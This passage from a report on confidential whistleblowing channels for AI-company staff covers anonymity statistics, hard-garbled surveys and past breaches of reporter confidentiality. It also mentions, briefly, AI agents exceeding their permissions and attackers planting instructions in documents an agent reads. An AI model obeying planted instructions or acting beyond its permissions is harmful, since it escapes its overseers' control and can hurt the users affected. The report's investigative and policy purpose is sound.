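A stricter approach is to replace the written account with answers chosen from a fixed list. ASRS doesn't need to do this, because it has thousands of similar accounts, which makes it hard to tell which pilot wrote any one of them. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports about AI agents avoid narrative text, and that each category be broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. They were writing mainly about companies' reports of security incidents, but their reasoning also applies to an insider's report.

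Combining several broad categories can produce a narrow one. Suppose a scheme receives 40 reports a year, spread evenly over five developers, four kinds of incident, three levels of severity and 12 months.

| What the scheme publishes about each report | Possible combinations | Chance that a report is the only one with its combination |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, kind, severity and month | 720 | 95% |
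| Developer, kind and quarter | 80 | 61% |
| Kind and quarter | 16 | 8% |

Leaving out the developer's name gives the most protection here, but users and investors will want to know which company had the problem. If the scheme publishes only combinations of details that appear in several reports, rare incidents, which may be the most important, will disappear from its statistics.

A manager can also probe published statistics by filing false reports, as he could with an escrow. If the scheme publishes a category only once it has five reports, he could file four and see whether the category appears. Publishing ranges instead of exact counts would at least hide how many real reports there are.

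Investigators lose a great deal when a report gives only categories. To reconstruct an incident involving an AI agent, Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of its messages, its reasoning, what it read from and wrote to memory, the tools it used and whose permissions it had. They also want to know how much freedom the agent had in practice, which may differ from what its designers intended. An investigator who had only "Agent exceeded its permissions, second quarter" could not tell whether a tool had malfunctioned, an attacker had planted instructions in a document the agent read, or an employee had approved the action without looking.

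But most of this evidence is in the developer's logs, so the insider doesn't have to supply it. If she tells a regulator in her report which system was involved and roughly when the incident happened, the regulator can demand the logs and get the details without quoting her. This works only while the logs exist. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and a report could easily stay in escrow longer than that.

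The channel should therefore prepare different versions for different readers. An investigator bound to secrecy could see the full account, the company could see a summary that any of the six witnesses could have written, and the public could see only the broad category of incident. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest varying the level of detail depending on whether a report will be published, used to reproduce the incident or used in court.

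### How hard garbling works

If the recipient's files leak, none of these methods hides who complained. Hard garbling does, but only for yes-or-no questions. The survey software records every "yes" correctly and changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". If the files leak, someone with a recorded "yes" can point out that the software may have put it there.

The true total is still possible to estimate. Let *t* be the share of people who really answer "yes" and *g* the share of "no" answers that the software changes. The recorded share of "yes" answers is

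*r* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*g*

and rearranging this gives

*t* = (*r* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*).

Suppose 5% of staff answer "yes" and the software changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". It will record 5% + 95% × 20% = 24% of answers as "yes". Anyone who knows the 20% rate can calculate the true share as (24% − 20%) ÷ 80% = 5%. But only 5 of every 24 recorded "yes" answers, or about 21%, are what the person actually said.

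That 21% applies only if whoever sees the answer knows nothing else about the person. A manager usually knows more. If he pressed an engineer to drop a concern, he may think there is a 50% chance that she will say so in the survey. Seeing a recorded "yes" raises his estimate to 50 ÷ (50 + 50 × 20%), or 83%. The lack of proof would matter in a formal dispute, but he may leave her off the next project without it.

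Researchers have used a related method, randomised response, since the statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. Each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. But frightened people ignore the die and say "no". This leaves fewer "yes" answers caused by the die for genuine complainants to hide among, so they become more reluctant to say "yes" too. The researchers also can't correct the total, because they no longer know how many people followed the die.

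Hard garbling avoids this because the software changes the answers. Even if everyone says "no", it will record about one in five answers as "yes". But people have to trust whoever runs the survey to garble the answers as promised and not to keep the originals.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at two factories owned by a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers from a local university institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About four-fifths of the workers were women, and 93% of the managers were men. The analysis covers 2,143 workers, mainly because the researchers discarded all 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the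 procedure for recording answers.

In one experiment, workers were randomly assigned to combinations of three measures. The first was hard garbling, which changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes". The second was rapport-building, in which the interviewer chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions. The third was leaving out questions about the worker's production team and supervisor. A comparison group answered direct questions, without the extra conversation, and named their team and supervisor.

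| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the comparison group who said "yes" | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase with hard garbling, in percentage points | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| The same increase relative to the comparison group | 45% | 290% | 271% |
| Chance that a team with one victim had another | 17% | 14% | 8% |

The increases are corrected for the answers that the software changed. The 290% and 271% increases look large partly because the starting rates were so low. The comparison group had about 400 workers, so 1.5% and 1.8% are only six or seven people each. The increases in percentage points are more reliable, and all three were statistically significant.

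Rapport-building had no statistically significant effect on reports of any of the three kinds of harassment. It may even have put some men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving the team and supervisor off the form had no clear effect either, although reports of physical harassment rose by 2.8 points, which could be chance. There were signs that the three measures worked better together, but a designer who can use only one should choose garbling over a friendlier interviewer or a shorter form.

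Boudreau and colleagues checked whether the increases came from workers' confusion or from the interviewer's assurance that it was "safe to report an issue". About 9% of the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but counting all of these people's answers as "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The interviewers then asked everyone another sensitive question, without garbling, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. The garbling group was no more likely to say "yes" to it, which suggests that the protection itself made the difference, rather than a general feeling of trust.

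The experiment can't show how many of the extra reports were true. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody falsely accused a supervisor, which is plausible when a complaint carries stigma and brings no reward. The assumption would be less plausible at a company where staff were campaigning to remove a manager, because garbling also protects people who lie.

The last row of the table shows that even for threats, the most common complaint, a team with one victim had only a 17% chance of having another. For sexual harassment, an escrow that requires two complaints from the same team would miss 92% of the teams with a victim. These figures cover only the workers whose answers the researchers could use, about seven per team, so some victims probably had fellow victims who weren't interviewed. But an escrow would also miss victims who don't take part, while garbling doesn't require a second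 victim.

### Where garbling fits at an AI developer

Garbling suits questions that many employees can answer and that a company can ask repeatedly. An independent body could ask all staff every six months, "Has anyone pressed you to drop a safety concern?" If the corrected rate rose from 5% to 12% after a product launch, the board would know it had a problem, even if nobody had filed a complaint. It could then hire outsiders to interview people across the whole department, so that no one would stand out for talking to them.

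Garbling doesn't suit reports of single events. Suppose the survey asks the six people who saw the test result whether their manager hid it. If all six say "no", there is still a 74% chance that the software will record at least one "yes". If one person says "yes", the investigator can't tell her answer from one the software changed, and has no account to check and nobody to question. Chloe needs a channel that accepts her story, because a garbled survey could at most show the board that people like her exist.

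The random changes also make small surveys unreliable. If five of 100 employees say "yes", the changes alone will typically throw the estimate off by about five percentage points, which is as large as the rate being measured. The Bangladesh survey reduced this problem by fixing the number of changes in advance, at two in every ten answers. With exactly 20 changes among the 100 employees, the typical error falls to about one point. But fixing the number also weakens the protection. If leaked files show three "yes" answers from a team of ten, the software could have changed only two of them, so at least one person really complained.

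Repeating the survey can weaken the protection too. Suppose the software makes a fresh random choice in each of four surveys. Someone who always answers "no" has only a 0.16% chance of being recorded as "yes" all four times. If 5% of staff always answer "yes" and the rest always answer "no", anyone with four recorded "yes" answers has a 97% chance of having really answered "yes". The organiser should therefore add up the answers after each survey and delete the individual records.

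Many AI staff could write the survey software themselves and will want to know what it does, so they may be harder to convince than the factory workers were. Publishing the code helps, but doesn't prove that the server runs it. If the garbling ran on each person's own computer, people could repeat the survey until it recorded a "no", which is the same weakness the die had. The secure hardware that Harvard's lab explored for escrows would work better, because staff could check which program was running without being able to influence it.

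The survey should also tell people how to report a specific event. It should show everyone the same instructions, whatever they answer, because a link that appeared only after a real "yes" would let the employer's monitoring software detect the answers that the garbling is meant to hide.

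## How confidentiality has been broken

Employers, journalists, prosecutors and hackers have all exposed, or tried to expose, people who reported in secret. Regulators and public inquiries have documented the employers' attempts in the most detail, because they could question the managers involved.

### Managers who searched for the author

In June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter about a man the bank had hired on the initiative of its chief executive, Jes Staley. The letter also questioned Staley's conduct. The bank's policy promised to protect the identity of anonymous whistleblowers unless its whistleblowing team found that their allegations were false and malicious. But the policy covered only employees, and Staley thought it did not apply because the letter's author claimed to be a shareholder.

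The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) describes what he did next. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find the author. Senior colleagues advised against it the next day, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and restarted the search without checking. The security team sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where someone had bought the postage, and what it cost. The team then tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and gave up in early August.

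The search did not identify the author. Staley paid fines of £321,230 to the Prudential Regulation Authority and a similar amount to a second regulator, the FCA, which together came to about 14% of his annual pay. According to the Bank of England, Barclays had to tell the regulators every year until the end of 2020 about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

The search would have been much harder if the whistleblowing team had kept the letter and envelope to itself. Instead, Staley received a copy of the letter, emailed it to a friend of the man it accused, and later had his office send the envelope to security. The security team also accepted his word that he had clearance, when it should have required written permission from the whistleblowing team. The policy should also have covered everyone who reports, because an employee may pose as an outsider for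 safety and can't prove she is an employee without giving up her anonymity. Since September 2016, British banks have had to protect "any person" who reports.

In October 2018, the widower of a patient at West Suffolk Hospital in England received an anonymous letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff". The writer claimed that an anaesthetist had once injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, and that the hospital had covered this up. The injection had happened, and several senior doctors had already complained about how the hospital handled it. The hospital's policy was that staff who raised genuine concerns would not face reprisals, but the executives decided the letter was malicious and set out to find its author.

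Outram (2021) reconstructed the search in *West Suffolk Review*. The executives assumed that the author had looked up the patient's address in her electronic records, which 201 people had opened. They cut the list to 131 and then to seven, by a process that nobody could fully explain to Outram. They overlooked paper records, and computers that anyone could use without a personal login. Four of the seven had earlier raised concerns about the anaesthetist, three of them about the injection itself.

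The hospital asked all seven for fingerprints and handwriting samples. One gave fingerprints and was no longer a suspect. The other six refused, though the hospital warned that refusing without a reason could be evidence against them. A handwriting expert compared samples from five people with the envelope and thought one of them had more likely than not written it. Nobody had told him there were 131 possible authors. An expert hired by that suspect challenged the finding.

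The search never established who wrote the letter, but executives accused one of the seven in a disciplinary investigation, which Outram considered unjust. Fifteen months later, all but one of the seven were still distressed and angry. The health regulator cut the hospital's rating for leadership from "outstanding" to "requires improvement". BBC News' *West Suffolk Hospital* reported that the hospital said it had apologised to the staff involved. West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the hospital, appointed two new guardians to hear staff concerns.

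Outram thought the executives should have asked why someone had written to the family instead of to them. But the hospital had a legitimate reason to ask whether someone had misused a patient's records, and an AI developer will nearly always be able to give a similar reason involving its own confidential information. A rule against all searches that could reveal a reporter is therefore unlikely to last. It would be more realistic to require approval for these searches from someone outside management, and to limit them to the suspected misuse of data.

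### Recipients who gave too much away

One of the West Suffolk anaesthetists, whom Outram calls Dr C, had lost her confidentiality before anyone wrote the letter. In July 2018 she sent the hospital's chair an email marked "In Confidence" about the self-injection. The chair passed it to the chief executive without asking her. Four days later the chief executive met her, supposedly to discuss the email, but confronted her with a list of complaints about her conduct. An investigation of her conduct followed, and then disciplinary proceedings.

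The chair should have asked Dr C before telling anyone. Even a summary without her name might have identified her, because she had already raised the matter with the chief executive in person, but she could have decided whether to take that risk. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, limits the damage one careless person can do. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the staff who receive an allegation know who made it, but the inspectors who investigate it do not.

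Journalists can also expose their sources through carelessness. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), mailed a classified report about Russian attacks on American election systems to The Intercept, a news site that invited anonymous leaks. She did not give her name. To check that the report was genuine, a journalist showed a copy to the government and told a government contractor that it had been postmarked in Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. The FBI found that six people had printed it, and that only Winner's work computer showed emails to The Intercept, which were about a podcast. A judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

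The Intercept faced no legal penalty. Its editor admitted that its handling of the document had fallen short, and its parent company helped pay for Winner's defence. The version it published also carried faint dots that some printers add to each page to record when and on which machine it was printed. A journalist who retyped the report, or only described it, would have revealed neither the creases nor the dots, but the NSA could still have checked who had printed it. An AI reporting channel should likewise assume that a developer can check who opened or printed any log or slide that the channel shows it.

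### Records that courts can reach

In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for British police investigating a murder, subpoenaed interviews that Boston College had recorded with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The project had promised to keep each interview secret until the speaker died. The college's contract with the project's director limited this promise to what American law allowed, but the agreement the interviewees signed did not mention the limit. An appeals court reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11. Prosecutors charged one man based on his tapes, and a court cleared him in 2019 after the judge ruled the tapes unreliable.

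The tapes held interviews rather than workplace reports, but the college had promised to keep them confidential until a set event, as some escrows do, and it could read everything it held. Fewer people would have been exposed if the college had been unable to decrypt the tapes or had told interviewees about the limit on confidentiality.

Court staff and lawyers can also reveal a name by accident. Maldives Independent's *Identity of secret witnesses compromised* (2019) reported that prosecutors in a murder case had named secret witnesses in a document that went to the defence. The judge warned the prosecutors but continued the hearing. A reporting channel can reduce this risk by giving prosecutors a code for each person who reports and keeping the list of names elsewhere.

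Well-documented cases of an employer using a lawsuit to get a reporter's name from an independent channel are hard to find. Such disputes may be rare, or they may end in settlements and sealed files. In April 2026, US senators Hassan and Banks (2026) asked the owner of a large American tip line whether it had ever shared identifying information because of a court order. A channel should publish every year whether it has done so.

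### The hacked tip line

The senators were writing about P3 Global Intel, which collects tips for police forces, schools and the US military. The company promised in its sales material that each tipster's identity would "remain anonymous at all times". In March 2026 a hacker announced the theft of 93 gigabytes of the company's data (Satter, 2026, *Hacker says they compromised millions of confidential police tips*).

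Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* found that the hack exposed more than 8.3 million records, dating from 1987 to 2025. The records included personal details of tipsters and the people they accused. The tip service P3 gave each tipster an ID and password for checking on a tip. Reporters found these stored in plain text, and also found conversations between tipsters and the people handling their tips.

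The hackers also revealed that P3 could record a tipster's internet address and keep it for up to 90 days. This feature was off by default, and P3 said it would release an address only on formal request after serious misuse, such as a threat to someone's life. But the client decided whether to switch the feature on, and the client might be the police force that the tip was about. Operators should describe a channel as confidential, not anonymous, if the recipient can switch off anonymity.

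Straight Arrow News' *Sandy Hook Promise and others use anonymous tips to prevent school shootings* reported a month later that the hackers were offering the data for $10,000. One record from 2018 held the name, phone number and email address of a teacher who had reported a threatening picture. The chief executive of Navigate360, which owns P3, had at first said the company had not confirmed that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The company had still not said whether it would warn the people affected. Education Week (2026) quoted an expert on school shootings who warned that exposure could harm both the tipsters and the people they had reported.

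If P3 had encrypted each tip so that only its recipient could read it, most of this text would have been unreadable to someone who broke into its servers. Deleting old tips would also have helped, because the teacher's details were of little use to anyone eight years later.

### Why better software is not enough

Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Snitches Get Stitches*, wanted to build a safer tool for leaking documents to journalists. After reviewing cases in which whistleblowers had been caught, they concluded that technology was a small part of the problem. In most cases published by a British whistleblowing charity, only a few people had known the information, and sometimes only one. Encryption doesn't solve this problem, because a manager with so few suspects can identify the source without reading the message.

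A secure tool can draw attention to the person using it. If a document leaks and only one of the six people who could open it has Signal, an encrypted messaging app, having Signal becomes a clue to who leaked it. Tor, the anonymity network that some escrow designs rely on, has the same weakness if the employer can see who connects to it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues suggest that a newspaper build any leaking tool into every copy of its ordinary app. The people running an AI reporting channel could similarly ask developers to put its software on every employee's phone, though employees would have to trust that the developer had not altered it.

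They also model whistleblowing as a game. A whistleblower decides whether to approach a journalist, who may or may not trust her. If the journalist publishes, her boss and his allies decide whether to suppress the story and whether to hunt for her. The outcome depends on whose side the public takes and on whether a regulator is strong enough to protect her.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that punishing the whistleblower is worth 10 to the boss, that he will search for her only if he expects to gain more than 2, and that there is a 70% chance that a regulator would protect her. If a search is certain to find her, his expected gain is 3, so he searches. If the chance of protection rises to 90%, his expected gain falls to 1 and he leaves her alone. Anonymity tools try to stop him by making the search harder, so that he would need to gain more than 3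 to bother. But when only six people knew, he can search by asking around, which is easy whatever software she used.

Her own decision depends on the journalist as well. If the chance that he trusts her is *w*, her payoff when he doesn't is *a*, and her average payoff when he does is *E*, she goes ahead only if

(1 − *w*)*a* + *wE* > 0.

Suppose *a* is −1, because she has taken a risk for nothing. If there is a 50% chance that he trusts her, *E* must be more than 1 for her to report. If the chance is 25%, *E* must be more than 3. Helping recipients check anonymous reports may therefore encourage more people to come forward than adding another layer of encryption would. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues call checking such reports the least researched part of the problem.

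The paper does not measure any of these quantities and covers only selected cases, so it can't show how much protection technology adds on average. It also deals mainly with leaks to the press. Its argument applies less to mass exposure like the P3 hack, which better software could have prevented, but it fits the searches at Barclays and West Suffolk well because neither involved breaking encryption.

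### How often reporters are identified

No public body appears to count how often confidential channels expose the people who use them, at AI companies or anywhere else. The closest figures come from surveys of US federal employees, reported in the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). More than 13,000 people responded in 1992 and more than 40,000 in 2010. The last row of the table below is the first row multiplied by the third.

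| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reported wrongdoing and said they were identified | 53% | 43% |
| Of those identified, said nothing happened to them | 37% | 44% |
| Of those identified, said managers threatened or punished them | 37% | 36% |
| Share of all who reported that were identified and then threatened or punished | 20% | 15% |

These figures are not breach rates, because many respondents had told their supervisor, who knew who they were. Only about 5% of those who saw wrongdoing in 2010 went to their agency's inspector general. A confidential channel should do much better than 43%. The figures are also old, and they record what respondents believed had happened to them.

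Some breaches never appear in surveys or news reports because the reporter doesn't know about them. If Barclays had identified the letter-writer, that person might have missed a promotion without learning why. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 people in the British construction industry, including whistleblowers and people who had raised safety concerns. More than 40 firms paid £3,000 a year each to use it. A worker who couldn't find a job had no reason to connect this with an old complaint. The federal surveys also reached only current employees, so they missed most of those who had lost their jobs.

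The operators of a reporting channel don't always know when it has been breached. P3's owner had claimed that its tools had not been breached in 20 years. The hackers embarrassed it by announcing the breach, but a spy or an employer who broke in would have kept quiet.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a small channel protects confidentiality. Suppose a channel has handled 100 reports with no known breach. Even if its operators would notice every breach, a true breach rate of 3% would still produce a clean record about 5% of the time. If they would notice only one breach in five, a rate of 15% would produce a clean record just as often. NASA's clean record in aviation rests on far more reports, but it too would not show breaches that no one noticed.

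### What to do after a breach

When confidentiality is broken, the channel should tell the reporter before it tells the developer, its own donors or the press. She needs to know who has the information, what the channel is still unsure of, and exactly what got out, because her name, her text and the time she sent it expose her to different degrees. The channel should not wait until it is certain, because a few days' warning might let her see a lawyer before her manager calls her in. When she first reports, the channel should agree with her on a safe way to reach her. If she is anonymous and has no inbox, a public notice may be the only option, and it should be vague enough not to confirm that anyone at a particular company reported.

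The channel should next preserve evidence by copying its access logs before it repairs anything. It should also stop collecting new reports on the affected system and record when the employer could first have learned the reporter's name. If the company dismisses her a week later, that date may help her prove retaliation. Her lawyer can ask the company to keep its own records, but a letter that names her could confirm a suspicion, so she should decide whether to send it.

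A court injunction to stop a leaked report from spreading works best against someone identifiable, such as an employer or a former member of the channel's staff who has a copy. It does little against anonymous hackers, and American courts rarely stop a newspaper from publishing. Applying for one can also draw attention to the leak, so the lawyer for the person who made the report should ask the court to keep her name out of the public file. If everyone at the company already knows she made it, an order protecting her job would help her more.

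Some reporters who are exposed will need money quickly. One person who used P3 had informed on a family linked to a drug cartel, and someone in that position may have to move house. An AI insider is more likely to need a lawyer, several months' salary or help with a visa. The channel should set up a fund before it opens, and the fund should be large enough to cover more than an average year's costs. Suppose the channel holds 50 reports, each has a 2% chance of exposure in a year, and helping one person costs $100,000. The average yearly cost is $100,000, but a single hack that exposes all 50 people would cost $5 million. Few non-profits could pay that, which is another reason to delete names early.

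Finally, once the channel has warned the people affected, it should publish what went wrong. Hassan and Banks' letter to Navigate360 lists good details to start with: what the hackers took, how many people the breach affected, how many employees could see personal data, and what help the company was offering. The channel should leave out anything that narrows down who reported, such as the name of a developer with only one exposed reporter.

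Failed attempts to identify a reporter should be public too. Staley's search found nobody, but when Barclays' board learned of it in early 2017, it commissioned an investigation and told the regulators in March. AI developers could commit to telling an outside body each year about every attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. A developer could still hide an attempt by leaving it out, but the security staff who carried out the search could then report that the developer had broken its commitment.

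## Whether insiders will use the channel

Even a fully confidential channel fails if nobody reports to it. AI insiders are willing to talk to someone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. They told a journalist, although SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

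### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied how people decide to report and what happens to them afterwards. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, mostly reading interviews and press reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and the most common industries were intelligence and energy.

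| What happened | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the sources. For example, 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have done.

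Beri and Baker also looked for what had made people hesitate. In 12 of the 17 cases where they could tell, the person had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Fear of retaliation (13 of 18) and fear of losing social standing (14 of 21) were about as common, but fear of legal consequences was less so (5 of 17). This suggests that people need to believe a channel will get something done, as well as protect them.

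All 30 overcame these fears, so the figures can't show which fear silences the most people. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by looking at colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little information to publish.

### What fame does to the figures

The anonymity figure is the least reliable, because an unnamed person rarely becomes a famous whistleblower. The sample has 26 people who did not seek anonymity and four who did. We would expect this split even if half of all whistleblowers were anonymous, as long as named whistleblowers were 6.5 times as likely to end up on a list. Beri and Baker accept that their figure is probably too low. They also suspect that some people were too distressed to think about anonymity. In an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half reported stress-related health problems.

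The focus on famous cases probably inflates the retaliation figure too. A dismissal gives journalists a story and often leads to a lawsuit, while a hazard that a company quietly fixes does neither. The retaliation rate for ordinary reports may lie between Beri and Baker's 57–67% and the 36% found among identified reporters in the 2010 survey of US federal employees, which missed most of those who had lost their jobs.

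There is better evidence that people move from internal to external reporting. *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 appeal from AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies, notes that about three-quarters of people who received SEC awards had first tried to raise the matter internally. AIWI also reviewed the cases of six named whistleblowers at technology companies, and all six had started inside the company. These are again only people whose reports became known, but the cases suggest that a developer usually gets the first chance to respond, and that many external reports begin as internal reports that were handled badly.

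### How much people use existing channels

The best-known figures on corporate hotlines come from NAVEX, which sells hotline software and so benefits when hotlines look useful. In its data for 2023, the median company received about 1.6 reports per 100 employees. Slightly more than half of reports were anonymous, and companies substantiated about 45% of the cases they closed. At the median rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive nearly 50 reports a year. People mostly use hotlines to report workplace conduct, so most of these reports would probably be about that, and very few could be about AI incidents.

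The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the year to September 2024 and paid awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. Most awards reward tips from earlier years, so these figures don't show what share of tips earn an award. The total also overstates how many people reported, because the SEC disclosed that two people had sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Critics say the office has too few staff, with only 30 to 50 people to sort through the tips.

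The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports its whistleblower tool has received. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reported that three dedicated staff would receive all reports. AIWI helped develop the tool's policies and acknowledged that it could not check how the protections worked in practice.

The only count of anonymous disclosures by AI insiders comes from AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. It selected 30 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and classed 16 as AI safety concerns. AIWI says anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. But the group campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, and its selection of cases can't show how common anonymous reporting is.

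The 16 cases also vary in subject, and include cuts to the time OpenAI spent on safety testing, which eight people described to the *Financial Times*, slow progress on a data centre project, and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics. Nearly all are press stories with unnamed sources. The journalist usually knows who such a source is, so most of these reports were confidential rather than anonymous. The cases still show why insiders choose the press, which can produce results that few hotlines can match. After one Meta employee's disclosure about chatbots that flirted with children, Meta changed its rules and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

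### What AI staff know about their own channels

No published survey shows what share of AI company staff know about or trust their internal channels. The closest evidence comes from interviews that AIWI drew on in *Call on AI companies*. Many of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their companies' systems. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how to report. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channel, rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually worried, so these interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

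Working with Coventry University, AIWI has since started surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it has not yet published results. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To check that they are insiders, the survey includes trivial questions that only someone at one of these companies should be able to answer. This protects respondents well, but they are volunteers and may not be representative. If 60% of them distrust their company's hotline, the share among all staff could be much lower.

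It is easier to find out what companies have published.

| Developer | Public whistleblowing policy in January 2026 | Published figures on use or outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, first published in October 2024 | None |
| Anthropic | Partly, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | No | None |

The policy information comes from AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and, for the scope of Anthropic's policy, AIWI's first comments on it. AIWI also compared six companies and found that none published the outcomes of reports. Some companies have a policy but keep it private, as two told the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

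Anthropic's policy helps only if staff can tell when the company has broken its scaling policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at only 34%. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Insiders know more, but an engineer may still struggle to say which promise a manager has broken.

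OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much more detailed. Staff and contractors can report through an anonymous "Integrity Line" that allows two-way messages, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify reporters. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to send an update within 30. It may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation.

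AIWI welcomed these deadlines, but they appear in the policy's section on misconduct. The section on AI safety concerns gives none. It says that the compliance team will tell the reporter when its review ends, and that the review is not a formal investigation but a check on whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If an engineer reported that a test was too weak to detect deception, the review could conclude that the right executive had approved the test and close the case without deciding whether the test was too weak. SB 53 entitles a covered employee to monthly updates, but AIWI found no explicit commitment to them in the policy.

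The policy also tells staff that they can report to outside authorities without notifying the company, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It does not say which rule covers outside evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch runs AIWI, and OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Even if the dispute is never settled, it can make staff more cautious, and a clear rule about evaluators would help them more than another promise not to retaliate.

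### When colleagues are expected to stay silent

An insider may trust the channel and still stay silent because she expects no one to back her up. Ercole's model of whistleblowing in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) shows how this can happen. Managers uphold a report only if a large enough share of colleagues, *s*, supports it. A colleague supports it only if the problem seems more severe than

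(*k* + *h* + *d* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ *b*.

Here *k* is the effort of giving evidence, and *h* is the harm a witness expects if investigators examine her own conduct. If she supports a report, she loses *d* compared with staying silent if managers reject it, and gets credit of *b* per unit of severity if they uphold it.

Suppose *k* is 1, *h* is 3, *d* is 2 and *b* is 1. If managers want half the colleagues to support a report, a colleague will speak up only about problems with a severity above 6. If they want three-quarters, the threshold rises to 10. An amnesty for witnesses, which removes *h*, would lower the first threshold from 6 to 3. Protecting the original reporter's job would not change either threshold, because the formula does not include her job.

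She, in turn, reports only if her chance of being upheld is greater than

(*p* + *c*) ÷ (*g* + *p*),

where *p* is her punishment if managers reject the report, *c* is the cost of reporting and *g* is what she gains if they uphold it. With *p* at 8, *c* at 2 and *g* at 10, she needs a 56% chance. If the law reduces *p* to 2, she needs only 33%. But if she expects all her colleagues to stay silent, her chance may be close to zero, and she won't report in either case.

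If the formula is applied strictly, job protection can therefore lead to more reports but no more upheld ones only if reporters overestimate their chances, since nobody gains from a report that is certain to fail. Conscience is another possible explanation. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 cases, and someone whose motive is strong enough may report even when she expects to lose.

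In the model, unclear records can also harm later reporters. Suppose a new manager thinks an organisation is equally likely to have a good reporting culture, in which 80% of reports are genuine, or a poor one, in which 40% are. The files mark past reports as "unsubstantiated" without saying whether anyone investigated them, and the manager assumes that half were investigated. Each entry multiplies the odds of a good culture by (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.75. After three entries, the manager thinks there is only a 30% chance that the culture is good, even if nobody investigated any of the reports. An AI reporting channel should therefore record "not investigated" and "investigated but not upheld" as different outcomes.

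### What NHS data add

Since 2016, NHS trusts in England have appointed "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians, whom staff can approach in confidence. The National Guardian's Office, which oversaw the scheme, counted about 20,000 cases in 2021–22 and about 32,000 in 2023–24. Responses to the annual NHS staff survey hardly changed over this period. About 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern.

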